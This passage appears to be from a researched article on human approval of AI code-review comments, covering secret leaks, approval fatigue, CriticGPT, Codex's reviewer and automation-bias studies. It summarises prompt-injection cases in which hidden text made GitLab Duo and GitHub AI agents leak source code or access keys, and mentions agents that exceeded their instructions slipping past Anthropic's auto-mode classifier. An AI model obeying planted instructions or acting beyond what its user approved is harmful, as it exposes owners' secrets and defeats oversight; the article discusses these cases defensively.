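Users can easily undo the separation by accident. The guide's setup steps have them log in to GitHub's command-line program with read access and "optionally" write access. A user who grants write access may leave the agent with a login that can post. The guide's safety checklist prohibits this, but readers may miss the checklist or not notice that it conflicts with the setup steps.

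This design also makes editing less convenient, because the guide posts the whole review as one block of text, while Tag1's reviewers can edit each comment beside the line it concerns. A team could get line-by-line editing without giving the agent a write token by using a short script that contains no AI. The script would use the token to turn the agent's file into a pending review, which the reviewer would then submit. A read-only token for the reviewer's account should still let the agent check the edited draft, because GitHub requires only read access to list a review's comments.

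For a small internal project, this is probably not worth the effort. If the agent publishes a draft too early, a few colleagues see some bad comments. On a client's project or a popular public one, early publication could be much more embarrassing, and the extra script would be little work by comparison.

### What else can leave through a comment

An AI comment can reveal private information as well as be wrong. An agent running on a developer's computer can often read much more than the pull request, including configuration files with passwords and code from other private projects. It could quote any of this while explaining a finding. GitLab emails the comments in a submitted review to everyone who receives notifications about the merge request, so deleting a comment later doesn't remove the emailed copies.

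Tag1 tells its reviewing agents to redact anything that looks like a secret before it reaches a public comment. The person approving the drafts provides a second check and would probably notice a password, but might not recognise ten lines of another client's code.

Outsiders can make this more likely through prompt injection, which means planting text that a model treats as instructions, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Anyone can open a pull request on most public projects, and the AI reviewer reads whatever they put in it.

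Two cases show that this can expose real data. The Hacker News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* (2025) reports Legit Security's finding that hidden text in a merge request could make Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, send private source code to an attacker's server. The company told GitLab in February 2025, and GitLab fixed the problem. Debian's *CVE-2025-6945* records a related flaw that GitLab fixed later, in which hidden text in merge request comments could leak information from confidential issues.

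An approval gate wouldn't have prevented the first leak, because the code could leak when the user's browser displayed Duo's answer, before the user had any comment to approve. Holding findings as drafts protects only against leaks through published comments.

The second case, from April 2026, did involve that route. Security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that planted text could make AI agents on GitHub reveal access keys, which can let an attacker use the owner's accounts. The agents were Anthropic's security reviewer, Google's Gemini agent and GitHub's Copilot agent, and they returned the keys in a comment or a commit, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid Guan rewards but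 published no security advisories, so people running older versions didn't know they were at risk.

If the agent's comment had stayed in draft, a reviewer might have noticed the key before anyone else saw it. But requiring approval for comments doesn't prevent commits, so the agent would also need to lack permission to make them.

The better protection comes before the agent runs. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* warns that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's pull request before any automated workflow runs on it. A person then checks the pull request before the AI reviews it, as well as the AI's comments afterward, although the maintainer has to spot text that the contributor may have hidden. Denying the agent access to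 passwords and unrelated private code is more reliable, because it then can't reveal them.

Neither kind of approval changes what the model's provider receives. Unless the team runs the model on its own machines, the code goes to an outside company before there are any findings to approve. Tag1 handles this by contract, sending its reviews through an Anthropic account that its data agreement covers.

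### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. It reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see before the tool runs a command or changes a file. A reviewer who relies on these prompts to stop an agent from submitting a draft may therefore approve the submission without reading the prompt.

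The 93% figure doesn't prove that users are careless, though, because most of the commands may well have been harmless and what the user wanted. Like a gate's acceptance rate, it doesn't show which decisions were right.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 sampled commands from Anthropic's staff. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A reviewer's instruction to "finish the review" might be mistaken for consent to submit it in the same way. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

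We also can't infer from the 93% figure how many AI findings a reviewer would publish. A permission prompt interrupts work the user has asked for, and approving it is the quickest way to continue, whereas deleting a draft comment interrupts nothing. Someone approving a command mostly needs to know whether it is safe and whether they wanted it, while someone reviewing a finding has to work out whether it is true and worth a colleague's time. Mozilla's reviewers, who had to make the second kind of judgement, published only about 8% of RevMate's findings.

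Tag1's reviewers might still become less careful, because their approval step resembles a permission prompt in that a comment goes through if they do nothing to it. As models improve and more comments turn out to be right, reviewers have less reason to check each one. Shorter lists would help, because a reviewer is much more likely to check five comments properly than twenty. *PR review assistant* suggests at most five comments on individual lines, each marked as a blocking problem or a suggestion.

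## OpenAI: people and a critic model reviewing code together

Tag1's reviewers edit AI-written comments before anyone else reads them. OpenAI tested a similar arrangement on code with known bugs, so its researchers could check whether people throw out real problems along with false ones, which the RevMate trial couldn't do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared critiques by people alone, by a model called CriticGPT alone, and by people who edited CriticGPT's critique.

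CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its error rates are out of date. OpenAI built it to help train ChatGPT rather than to review colleagues' code. ChatGPT learned partly from ratings by paid contractors, and a contractor who overlooks a bug may reward the model for writing it. OpenAI hoped that giving contractors CriticGPT's list of likely problems would make their ratings more accurate.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

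For one of the two test sets, contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that a critic model missed in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The other set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier contractor had noticed.

The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones, and harder to find, since a person had already found every natural bug. But the natural bugs are the fairer test because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted ones.

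People writing critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per program. In the team condition, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, and the contractor could keep, edit or delete them and add others. As with Tag1's drafts, a comment stayed in unless someone removed it.

Other contractors, given a description of the known bug, then rated four critiques of the same program side by side without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they scored whether each critique pointed out that bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained an invented problem or a nitpick. They also gave each critique an overall score.

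One sample critique shows why the researchers scored these separately. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

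### Whether the team caught fewer bugs

On inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of unaided people more than 80% of the time. The gap was much smaller on natural bugs:

| Who wrote the critique | Severe problems caught | Invented problems | Preferred over an unaided person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | fewest | fewest | – |
| Person editing CriticGPT's critique | about as many as CriticGPT | in between | 60.4% |
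| CriticGPT alone | more than a person | most of the three | 62.8% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. An even split would be 50%, so the benefit was modest. The two percentages in the table are too close to show whether editing made CriticGPT's critiques better or worse overall, because each has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, even at a confidence level of only 69%.

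McAleese and colleagues report that the team caught a similar number of bugs to the model alone while inventing fewer problems. They show the rates only as bar charts, without percentages, so it's hard to be more exact. The contractors seem to have passed most of the valid comments (a high t in the precision formula) and a smaller share of the invalid ones (a lower f), as an approval gate should.

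I'd-rather-trust-it optimism needs some tempering, though.

The contractors could add their own comments, which may have replaced real ones they deleted, although additions were fairly rare. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities, so the evidence on invented problems is weaker than the evidence on known bugs.

Contractors working with CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, possibly because its ready-made list narrowed their own search. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors also made commission errors, in which they sometimes believed problems that CriticGPT had invented and made rating mistakes as a result.

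Another experiment suggests that the critiques could draw attention to problems people had missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who took a second look with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such low ratings to answers first rated flawless only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is probably because CriticGPT flagged the more suspicious answers.

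In the most objective test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the problem's tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. Raters may like a critique even when it does little to help them choose correctly.

### Making the critic stricter

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. The software made CriticGPT quote passages of the code and comment on them, and searched over 28 samples for each program. It then kept the critique with the highest value of

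score = predicted quality + (length modifier × number of quoted passages)

The predicted quality came from a reward model, a second model trained to predict contractors' overall ratings. For example, one critique might have a predicted quality of 1.0 and comment on two passages, while another has 0.4 and comments on five. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores 1.2 and the longer one 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer critique ranks first, with 1.9 to the shorter one's 1.6. Anyone running the critic can therefore get longer or shorter lists of comments by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic.

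This setting is an alternative to an approval gate because it also reduces false comments, without taking a reviewer's time. A team considering a gate should compare it with a stricter AI reviewer as well as an unfiltered one. In the 2024 study, people working with CriticGPT produced fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone did at any setting tested, at a similar level of thoroughness. This is probably because a person can check a claim against the code, whereas the reward model only predicts how much a contractor will like the critique.

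Automatic filters can now also do some of that checking. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes three tiers of Copilot review. The cheapest, Lite, runs four AI reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it, so it can discard a real bug that only one spotted. Balanced uses three reviewers and another to check their findings, and Max uses eight reviewers and a checker. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but a file outside the pull request showed that the app already handled this. Anthropic's verification step has a similar purpose.

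In GitHub's tests, 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, and it caught an estimated 61% of issues, at a median cost of $1.18 per review. Max caught 67% for $7.90. If the hypothetical reviewer from the precision example (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) vetted 100 of Balanced's comments, they would block 20 of the 25 false ones and lose seven or eight real ones. That's still worthwhile if false comments are harmful enough. But Balanced leaves only a little over one comment per review, so an author doesn't have much to sort through even without vetting.

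The right balance between finding issues and avoiding false alarms still depends on the user. GitHub's benchmark for AI reviewers lets people choose how much weight its rankings give to each (Help Net Security, *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026).

### Contractors are not colleagues

The programs in the 2024 study were short. Answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 40 lines of code, and the critic couldn't look at other files. Every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT invented problems in sound code. This gap matters because RevMate tended to produce trivial comments when it had found nothing wrong.

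The contractors had never worked on the code and had no colleague waiting for their comments. A maintainer may know why a strange-looking line is there, which should make false findings easier to reject. But the contractors had far more time than Ubisoft's reviewers, who typically spent under a minute per pull request on RevMate's findings. People working at that speed may not be able to remove invented problems without also losing real ones.

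### Why OpenAI's deployed reviewer favours precision

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier work such as CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, which helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

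They deliberately gave up some recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, to make its comments more reliable. Their reasoning is that developers stop using a safety tool that is slow or noisy. During training, by contrast, they want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. They express the value of showing someone a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

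Here P is a probability and each C is a cost. Writing S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the damage from a false alarm, a finding is worth showing when

P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If fixing a real bug now saves five hours later, the finding is worth showing when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. If the fix saves only 40 minutes, the threshold is 50%.

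So for serious bugs, the formula can justify reporting quite doubtful suspicions, even though this lowers precision. It favours precision more strongly if F includes the loss of developers' trust.

Projects can choose their own balance between reporting only the most certain, critical problems and sharing as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions across this range. In its current documentation, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, OpenAI tells users to put their own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md.

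### How often authors acted on comments

Authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate at Ubisoft was higher, at 74%, but it covered only comments that human reviewers had already selected. OpenAI's rate doesn't show how many comments were correct, because some authors may have agreed with a comment but put off the fix, and others may have changed sound code because of a false comment.

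The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known issues, it consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code. This is somewhat concerning because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the writer.

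### No approval before publication

By late 2025, the reviewer was automatically checking every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Trębacz and colleagues describe no step at which a person approves its comments before they appear, though many engineers run it privately with a "/review" command before they push their code.

In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the written account, Trębacz (2025) gives a good reason to doubt quick human judgements. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Trębacz also recalled several comments on Trębacz's own code that looked wrong until an hour of digging showed that Codex was right. If a reviewer had been approving comments before publication and rejecting them as quickly as Ubisoft's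 reviewers did, those comments would probably have been thrown away.

Trębacz had also started to see people rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe, although missed issues weren't yet a prominent problem. This reliance can lead to omission errors, and a high-precision setting may make them more likely. At that setting, the reviewer reports fewer of the possible bugs it finds, and the code's author can't tell whether it withheld something or found nothing.

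OpenAI has since made human review of pull requests optional for one product that its agents build. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for more reviews and keeps revising until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Because Codex must satisfy every reviewer, a false comment could easily lead it to change sound code, though it wouldn't waste a human author's time.

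## An experiment with 29 developers: what reviewers overlook when they start from an AI review

OpenAI's contractors, working from CriticGPT's list of bugs, caught about as many as CriticGPT did alone, possibly because the list narrowed their own search. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted problems in small programs and asked 29 developers with industry experience to review them, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. Developers who had ChatGPT's review reported more issues but did not find more of the planted ones.

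ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, so the number of problems it missed is mostly of historical interest. The developers' behaviour is probably less dated, because reviewers who are given a list of AI findings still have to decide how hard to look for other problems.

### How the experiment worked

The participants had programmed for 11.4 years on average, and 24 of the 29 had both reviewed other people's code and had colleagues review theirs. They worked on six programs, including a stopwatch, a maze generator and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java and a Python version, ranging from 75 to 528 lines.

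The researchers planted 48 issues in these 12 versions. About 70% were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, and the rest made it behave wrongly. Reviewers find a similar mix in practice. The researchers avoided obvious bugs, such as ones that crash the program, because developers rarely submit those for review.

Each developer was supposed to review three programs: one without an AI review, one with a review that ChatGPT wrote from a one-sentence prompt, and one with a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told participants that it was generated automatically. It stood in for a future AI reviewer that finds every important issue.

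The AI comments were already in the code editor when developers opened the program. They could edit or delete these comments and add their own, much as Tag1's reviewers can with a draft. Some developers didn't finish all three reviews, so the researchers selected 72 of the 96 completed reviews to give each condition 24 reviews of the same programs.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
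|---|---|---|---|
| Issues on the list at the start (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues that the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
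| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### The issues ChatGPT had missed

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from one of these reviews reported a median of 50% of the issues, the same as developers who started without one.

We would expect more from combining a developer's review with ChatGPT's. Suppose a developer working alone finds half of the planted issues and is equally good at finding the ones ChatGPT missed. With 42% already on the list, finding half of the other 58% would bring the total to 71%. Going from 42% to 50% means finding only about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT missed. This figure is rough because it compares a mean with a median, but the gap is large.

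Omission errors would produce that pattern. One planted bug made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16, and ChatGPT didn't report it. A reviewer with a long, sensible-looking list of other problems might well assume that such a basic mistake would be on it. A developer at Beko worried about the same reasoning, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice*: "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

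Another possible explanation is that the issues ChatGPT missed were the harder ones, which people would have missed anyway. Tufano and colleagues could have tested this by reporting how often unaided developers found those issues, but they didn't.

They rely instead on where people commented. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but unaided developers differed more in which lines they chose. In three unaided reviews of the Java number converter, eight issues were in places that only one of the three developers commented on. In three reviews that started from ChatGPT's list, only three were.

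Some of this overlap is automatic, because three people who keep the same ChatGPT comments will cover the same lines even if each then searches the rest of the program thoroughly. The issues they added themselves are more informative. Developers with ChatGPT's list added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that unaided developers found. But ChatGPT had already listed some of the issues they would have found themselves, so this comparison exaggerates the decline.

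Developers who received the complete list added about 5.6 issues that the researchers hadn't planted. Unaided developers found roughly the same number, assuming about two of their 7.7 issues were planted. This is some evidence against narrowing, since having a list didn't in itself stop people from searching. A list of four comments may leave a reviewer with more time and patience than a list of nine, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of length.

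The sample is also small. Each program contained four planted issues on average, so finding one more or one fewer changes a review's score by about 25 percentage points. In the paper's statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be too small and call for replications. Omission error is still the most natural interpretation, but it's far from proven.

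### More comments, but mostly minor ones

Reviews that started from ChatGPT's list averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided reviews. The code's author has to read the whole review, so a longer one is better only if the extra comments are worth reading.

Two outside developers rated the seriousness of each issue from 1 (the author could leave it) to 3 (it should block approval). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One ChatGPT comment that both raters considered minor called a method's logic sound but suggested adding comments to explain its conditions, although the code was already fairly clear.

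Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review helped people report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. By "high-severity" they mean the planted issues, most of which were maintainability problems rather than bugs. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the small difference between ChatGPT's extra issues and people's own may not mean much. A safer conclusion is that ChatGPT's list added many comments without helping developers find more of the planted issues.

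### Whether developers accepted false findings

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. This appears to be an average of each review's percentage, because the overall totals give about 81% (7.1 of 8.8). Both figures are much higher than the 7–8% of findings that reviewers published with RevMate.

The different defaults probably explain much of the gap. RevMate's reviewers had to act to publish a comment, whereas in this experiment comments stayed in the review unless the developer removed them. The developers also had no colleague to annoy with a trivial comment, and no knowledge of the project that might have helped them recognize a pointless suggestion.

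Tufano and colleagues say that the developers considered most of the issues ChatGPT reported valid, but nobody checked whether they were. The severity scale started at "low" and had no option for "false". Keeping 89% of what ChatGPT reported was good judgement if nearly all of it was true, but it meant many commission errors if a third of it was false.

The complete list doesn't measure commission errors either, because everything on it was true. To measure them, the researchers would have had to plant false comments as well as real bugs, much as Skitka's flight experiment included wrong instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence about what reviewers miss, but its 89% isn't evidence that they approve whatever an AI reviewer reports.

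### No time saved

Developers took 42 minutes on average without an AI review and 56 minutes with one from ChatGPT. They took about as long with the complete list, even though all its comments were correct, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. With that list, reading and writing comments took 17 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for writing a review from scratch.

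These differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements because they were clearly wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down, but it also gives no evidence that they save time, at least when the reviewer still reads the code.

The AI reviews didn't make developers significantly more confident either. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding a program, which a list of its problems doesn't provide. The lack of a significant increase is mildly reassuring, because a list that made developers more confident without making their reviews more complete would be worse than no list.

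### What has changed since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a replication with a stronger model. Yang and colleagues still relied on this experiment in October 2026 when they warned against trusting AI reviews too much. Crupi and colleagues, who include Tufano, say they plan controlled experiments on how human and AI reviewers can best work together.

Better models change the trade-off even if people behave as before. Suppose an AI reviewer lists 72% of the known bugs, about the share that the best tool reached in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. A human reviewer who finds one in seven of the remaining bugs ends up with 76%, far above the 50% that developers reached alone in 2024. One who finds half of the remaining bugs ends up with 86%. Starting from a good list may now be much better than having no list, while still leaving bugs that an independent reading would catch. These figures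 are only illustrative because they combine very different kinds of code and bugs.

A better list may also give reviewers more reason not to look beyond it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

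Approval gates were common in the same survey. Among developers who answered questions about their use of AI in reviews, 46% had AI generate comments and chose which to post, and 39% edited them before posting. Fewer posted them unchanged, either automatically (23%) or by hand (13%). The groups overlap because people could choose several answers.

Developers were still positive overall, with 78% saying AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% saying it had made them worse. A reviewer may catch more with AI and still worry about having skimmed the rest. But these percentages reflect opinions, and reviewers can't easily count the bugs they missed. For most of the problems they identified with AI review, Newman and colleagues reported strategies that developers found helpful, but they had none for overreliance.

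Other recent studies measured behaviour, but with AI-written code instead of AI findings. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. Some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer in the more complex code, but scanned them no more closely. This doesn't show whether an AI comment draws attention away from the unmarked lines around it, but an eye-tracking study could test that quite easily.

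*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the agents' code was usually fine. Something similar could happen to people who approve AI findings every day, but an experiment in which each person does three reviews can't detect the change.

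### Automation bias outside code review

Much larger experiments have tested whether people accept wrong suggestions from an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

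False code review findings probably differ in a similar way. A reviewer can immediately reject a comment about a function that doesn't exist, but a false claim about how two parts of a system interact can be much harder to spot. The percentages don't apply to code review, since the participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for about £2. The task also couldn't produce omission errors in the code review sense, because each screen showed one figure to accept or reject and there was nothing else to find.

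Pathologists are a closer match, because they are experts who make this kind of judgement at work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned.

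The 7% is 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI. In those 38 cases, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include cases that the expert had got wrong the first time, so the share must be higher among initially correct judgements, and it would be higher still among those where the AI was wrong. Some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks without any AI, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

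In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. The experts' average error also fell with AI support, so the AI helped overall despite the mistakes it caused.

This study's findings don't transfer directly to code review either. The AI gave an estimate for every image, so the experts never had to notice anything it had left out. Pathologists can also adjust their own estimates partway towards the AI's, whereas a code reviewer must decide whether a specific claim about the code is true and can often test it by running the program.

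Experts may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with no stake in the result. Tufano's participants fall in between, since they were experts at reviewing code but had no stake in these toy programs. A maintainer who will have to fix any bugs they miss has more reason to keep looking.

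### Reviewing the code before seeing the AI's findings

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code and write their own comments before they see the AI's review. The AI's review then can't influence their first reading, but it can still show them what they missed. The proposal is sensible but untested, because the experiment had no condition in which developers worked in that order.

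Reviewing the code before reading the AI's findings should add little time for someone who was going to read the whole change anyway, since starting from ChatGPT's list saved no time in the experiment. The reviewer still has to check the AI's findings afterwards, but can skip any that match their own.

For a team whose reviewers only check the AI's list, the recommendation means adding a full human review. Unaided developers took 42 minutes on average to review programs of at most 528 lines. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were already stretched and would struggle to find that much time. The company could more realistically reserve full reviews for changes where a missed bug would do serious harm.

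Working separately has another advantage, because two independent lists allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the reviewer finds six real issues and the AI finds five, with three in common. The AI found half of the reviewer's issues, so if it found about half of all issues, there are around ten in total:

estimated total = 6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together they have found eight bugs, which leaves about two still to find. This estimate is usually too low because obvious bugs tend to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap. Still, a small overlap is a useful sign that the change needs another look. We can't learn anything from the overlap if the reviewer has already seen the AI's list.

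### Developers at WirelessCar preferred to see the AI review first

Reviewers may not want to work in this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds of AI help with ten developers at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. Each developer reviewed two of the company's real pull requests. For one, the assistant started by giving a summary and a list of possible problems, while for the other it only answered questions when asked. The assistant used OpenAI's o4-mini model and could search the code and the written requirements behind the change.

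Most developers preferred to have the AI review first, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions as they went when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. One developer also considered risk, and would let the AI do most of the work on a small change that couldn't cause much harm.

Using the AI first on low-risk changes makes sense, because a missed bug there does little damage. The preference for using it first on unfamiliar code is more worrying, because reviewers who don't know the code are the least able to notice what the AI missed. But they might not find much on their own either, and an explanation of the change could help them ask better questions.

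The study didn't count the bugs that developers found, so it can't show which approach produced better reviews. It also didn't test Tufano's recommendation, because developers using the on-demand version could question the AI as soon as they started and never received a full AI review at the end. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had designed that version partly in response to Tufano's finding that highlighted lines can make reviewers miss other problems.

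Some participants noticed the risk themselves. One worried about concentrating so much on the AI's suggestions that "maybe I could miss something else". The same developer suggested that the AI first summarise what the code does, and that the reviewer then look for problems before asking the AI, "Are there any further issues?"

The best compromise may be for a tool to show the summary immediately and keep the findings hidden until later. Much of the praise for the AI-first version was for its overview of the change, which doesn't have to include any findings. The summary could still mislead the reviewer about what the code does, but it wouldn't point to certain lines and make the others look safe.

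### Making reviewers commit to their own findings

If reviewers can choose the order, many will probably read the AI's findings first, especially when they're busy. A tool could prevent this by hiding the findings until the reviewer has saved some comments or confirmed that they found nothing. This would also record what the reviewer noticed without help, so a team could check whether its reviewers still find bugs that the AI misses.

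A team on GitHub can try this without new software. A reviewer using Andrews's method could skip the agent's first draft, write the comments alone and ask the agent only to check them.

In a related proposal, *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) suggests adding "productive friction" when developers use AI-written code, such as asking them to confirm explicitly that they want to use it, or giving them a checklist. The idea could apply to AI findings too, but a confirmation button does little to slow down reviewers with approval fatigue, and a hurried reviewer could look for ten seconds and confirm that they found nothing.

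It also matters which choice takes more effort. Some of Beck's participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others could just mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer, but a team that wants to catch false findings should still be careful about making rejection harder. Requiring a written reason for each deleted comment could have the same effect. Asking for a reason to publish a comment, such as the line of code that proves it, would add the work to publishing instead.

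The other way to protect the reviewer's first reading is to have the author deal with the AI's findings before asking anyone else for a review. The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed rated this kind of check before human review as the most helpful strategy. The reviewer then has few or no AI comments to read, and doesn't need to wait before seeing them. But knowing that an AI has already checked the code may be enough to make a reviewer less careful. In interviews with Newman and colleagues, some developers said that when they could trust AI review to clear up defects, they concentrated on the overall design and worried less about the details. A reviewer who does this would be less likely to catch a bug that both the author and the AI had missed.

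## The Linux kernel: maintainers relay AI reviews, or a bot sends them

A false AI comment on a Linux kernel mailing list can go to every subscriber and stays in the public archives, whereas one in a company's code review wastes the time of a few colleagues. Kernel developers disagree about whether a maintainer should read AI findings before anyone else does, and parts of the project have made different choices.

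The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its developers review code by email instead of on a pull request page. The author of a change sends a patch, or a series of related patches, to the mailing list for the relevant subsystem, such as networking or a particular file system. Subscribers reply with comments, the author posts a new version, and the subsystem's maintainers decide when to merge it. The kernel documentation page *Feature and driver maintainers* suggests response times of two working days in fast subsystems such as networking and up to a few weeks in slower ones.

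A mailing list has no equivalent of the private drafts that Tag1's reviewers edit on GitHub, and nobody can recall a sent email from every inbox, so any filtering has to happen before it is sent.

### Networking delayed its AI reviews

By late 2025, the networking subsystem was running an AI reviewer on incoming patches, alongside build tests and other automatic checks. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) credit its prompts to Chris Mason, a kernel developer. According to the same slides, maintainers spend more than 10% of their time reviewing patches from one-time contributors to obscure parts of the kernel, which may help explain the interest in automation.

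In January 2026, Russell King posted 22 patches for a network driver. The AI reviewer flagged a problem in one patch that it had passed in the previous version. King (2026), in *[PATCH net-next v2 06/22] net*, could see there was a problem but not what it was. The text of the review would stay hidden for about nine more hours, or about 19 for King because of the time zone. By that estimate, networking held reviews back for roughly 12 hours after a patch arrived.

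Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who looked after the system mostly alone and at weekends, released the reviews by hand. Kicinski (2026) told King in the same thread that the first one looked right and the rest were still unread. He wrote this ten hours after King's complaint, by which time the reviews should have opened anyway.

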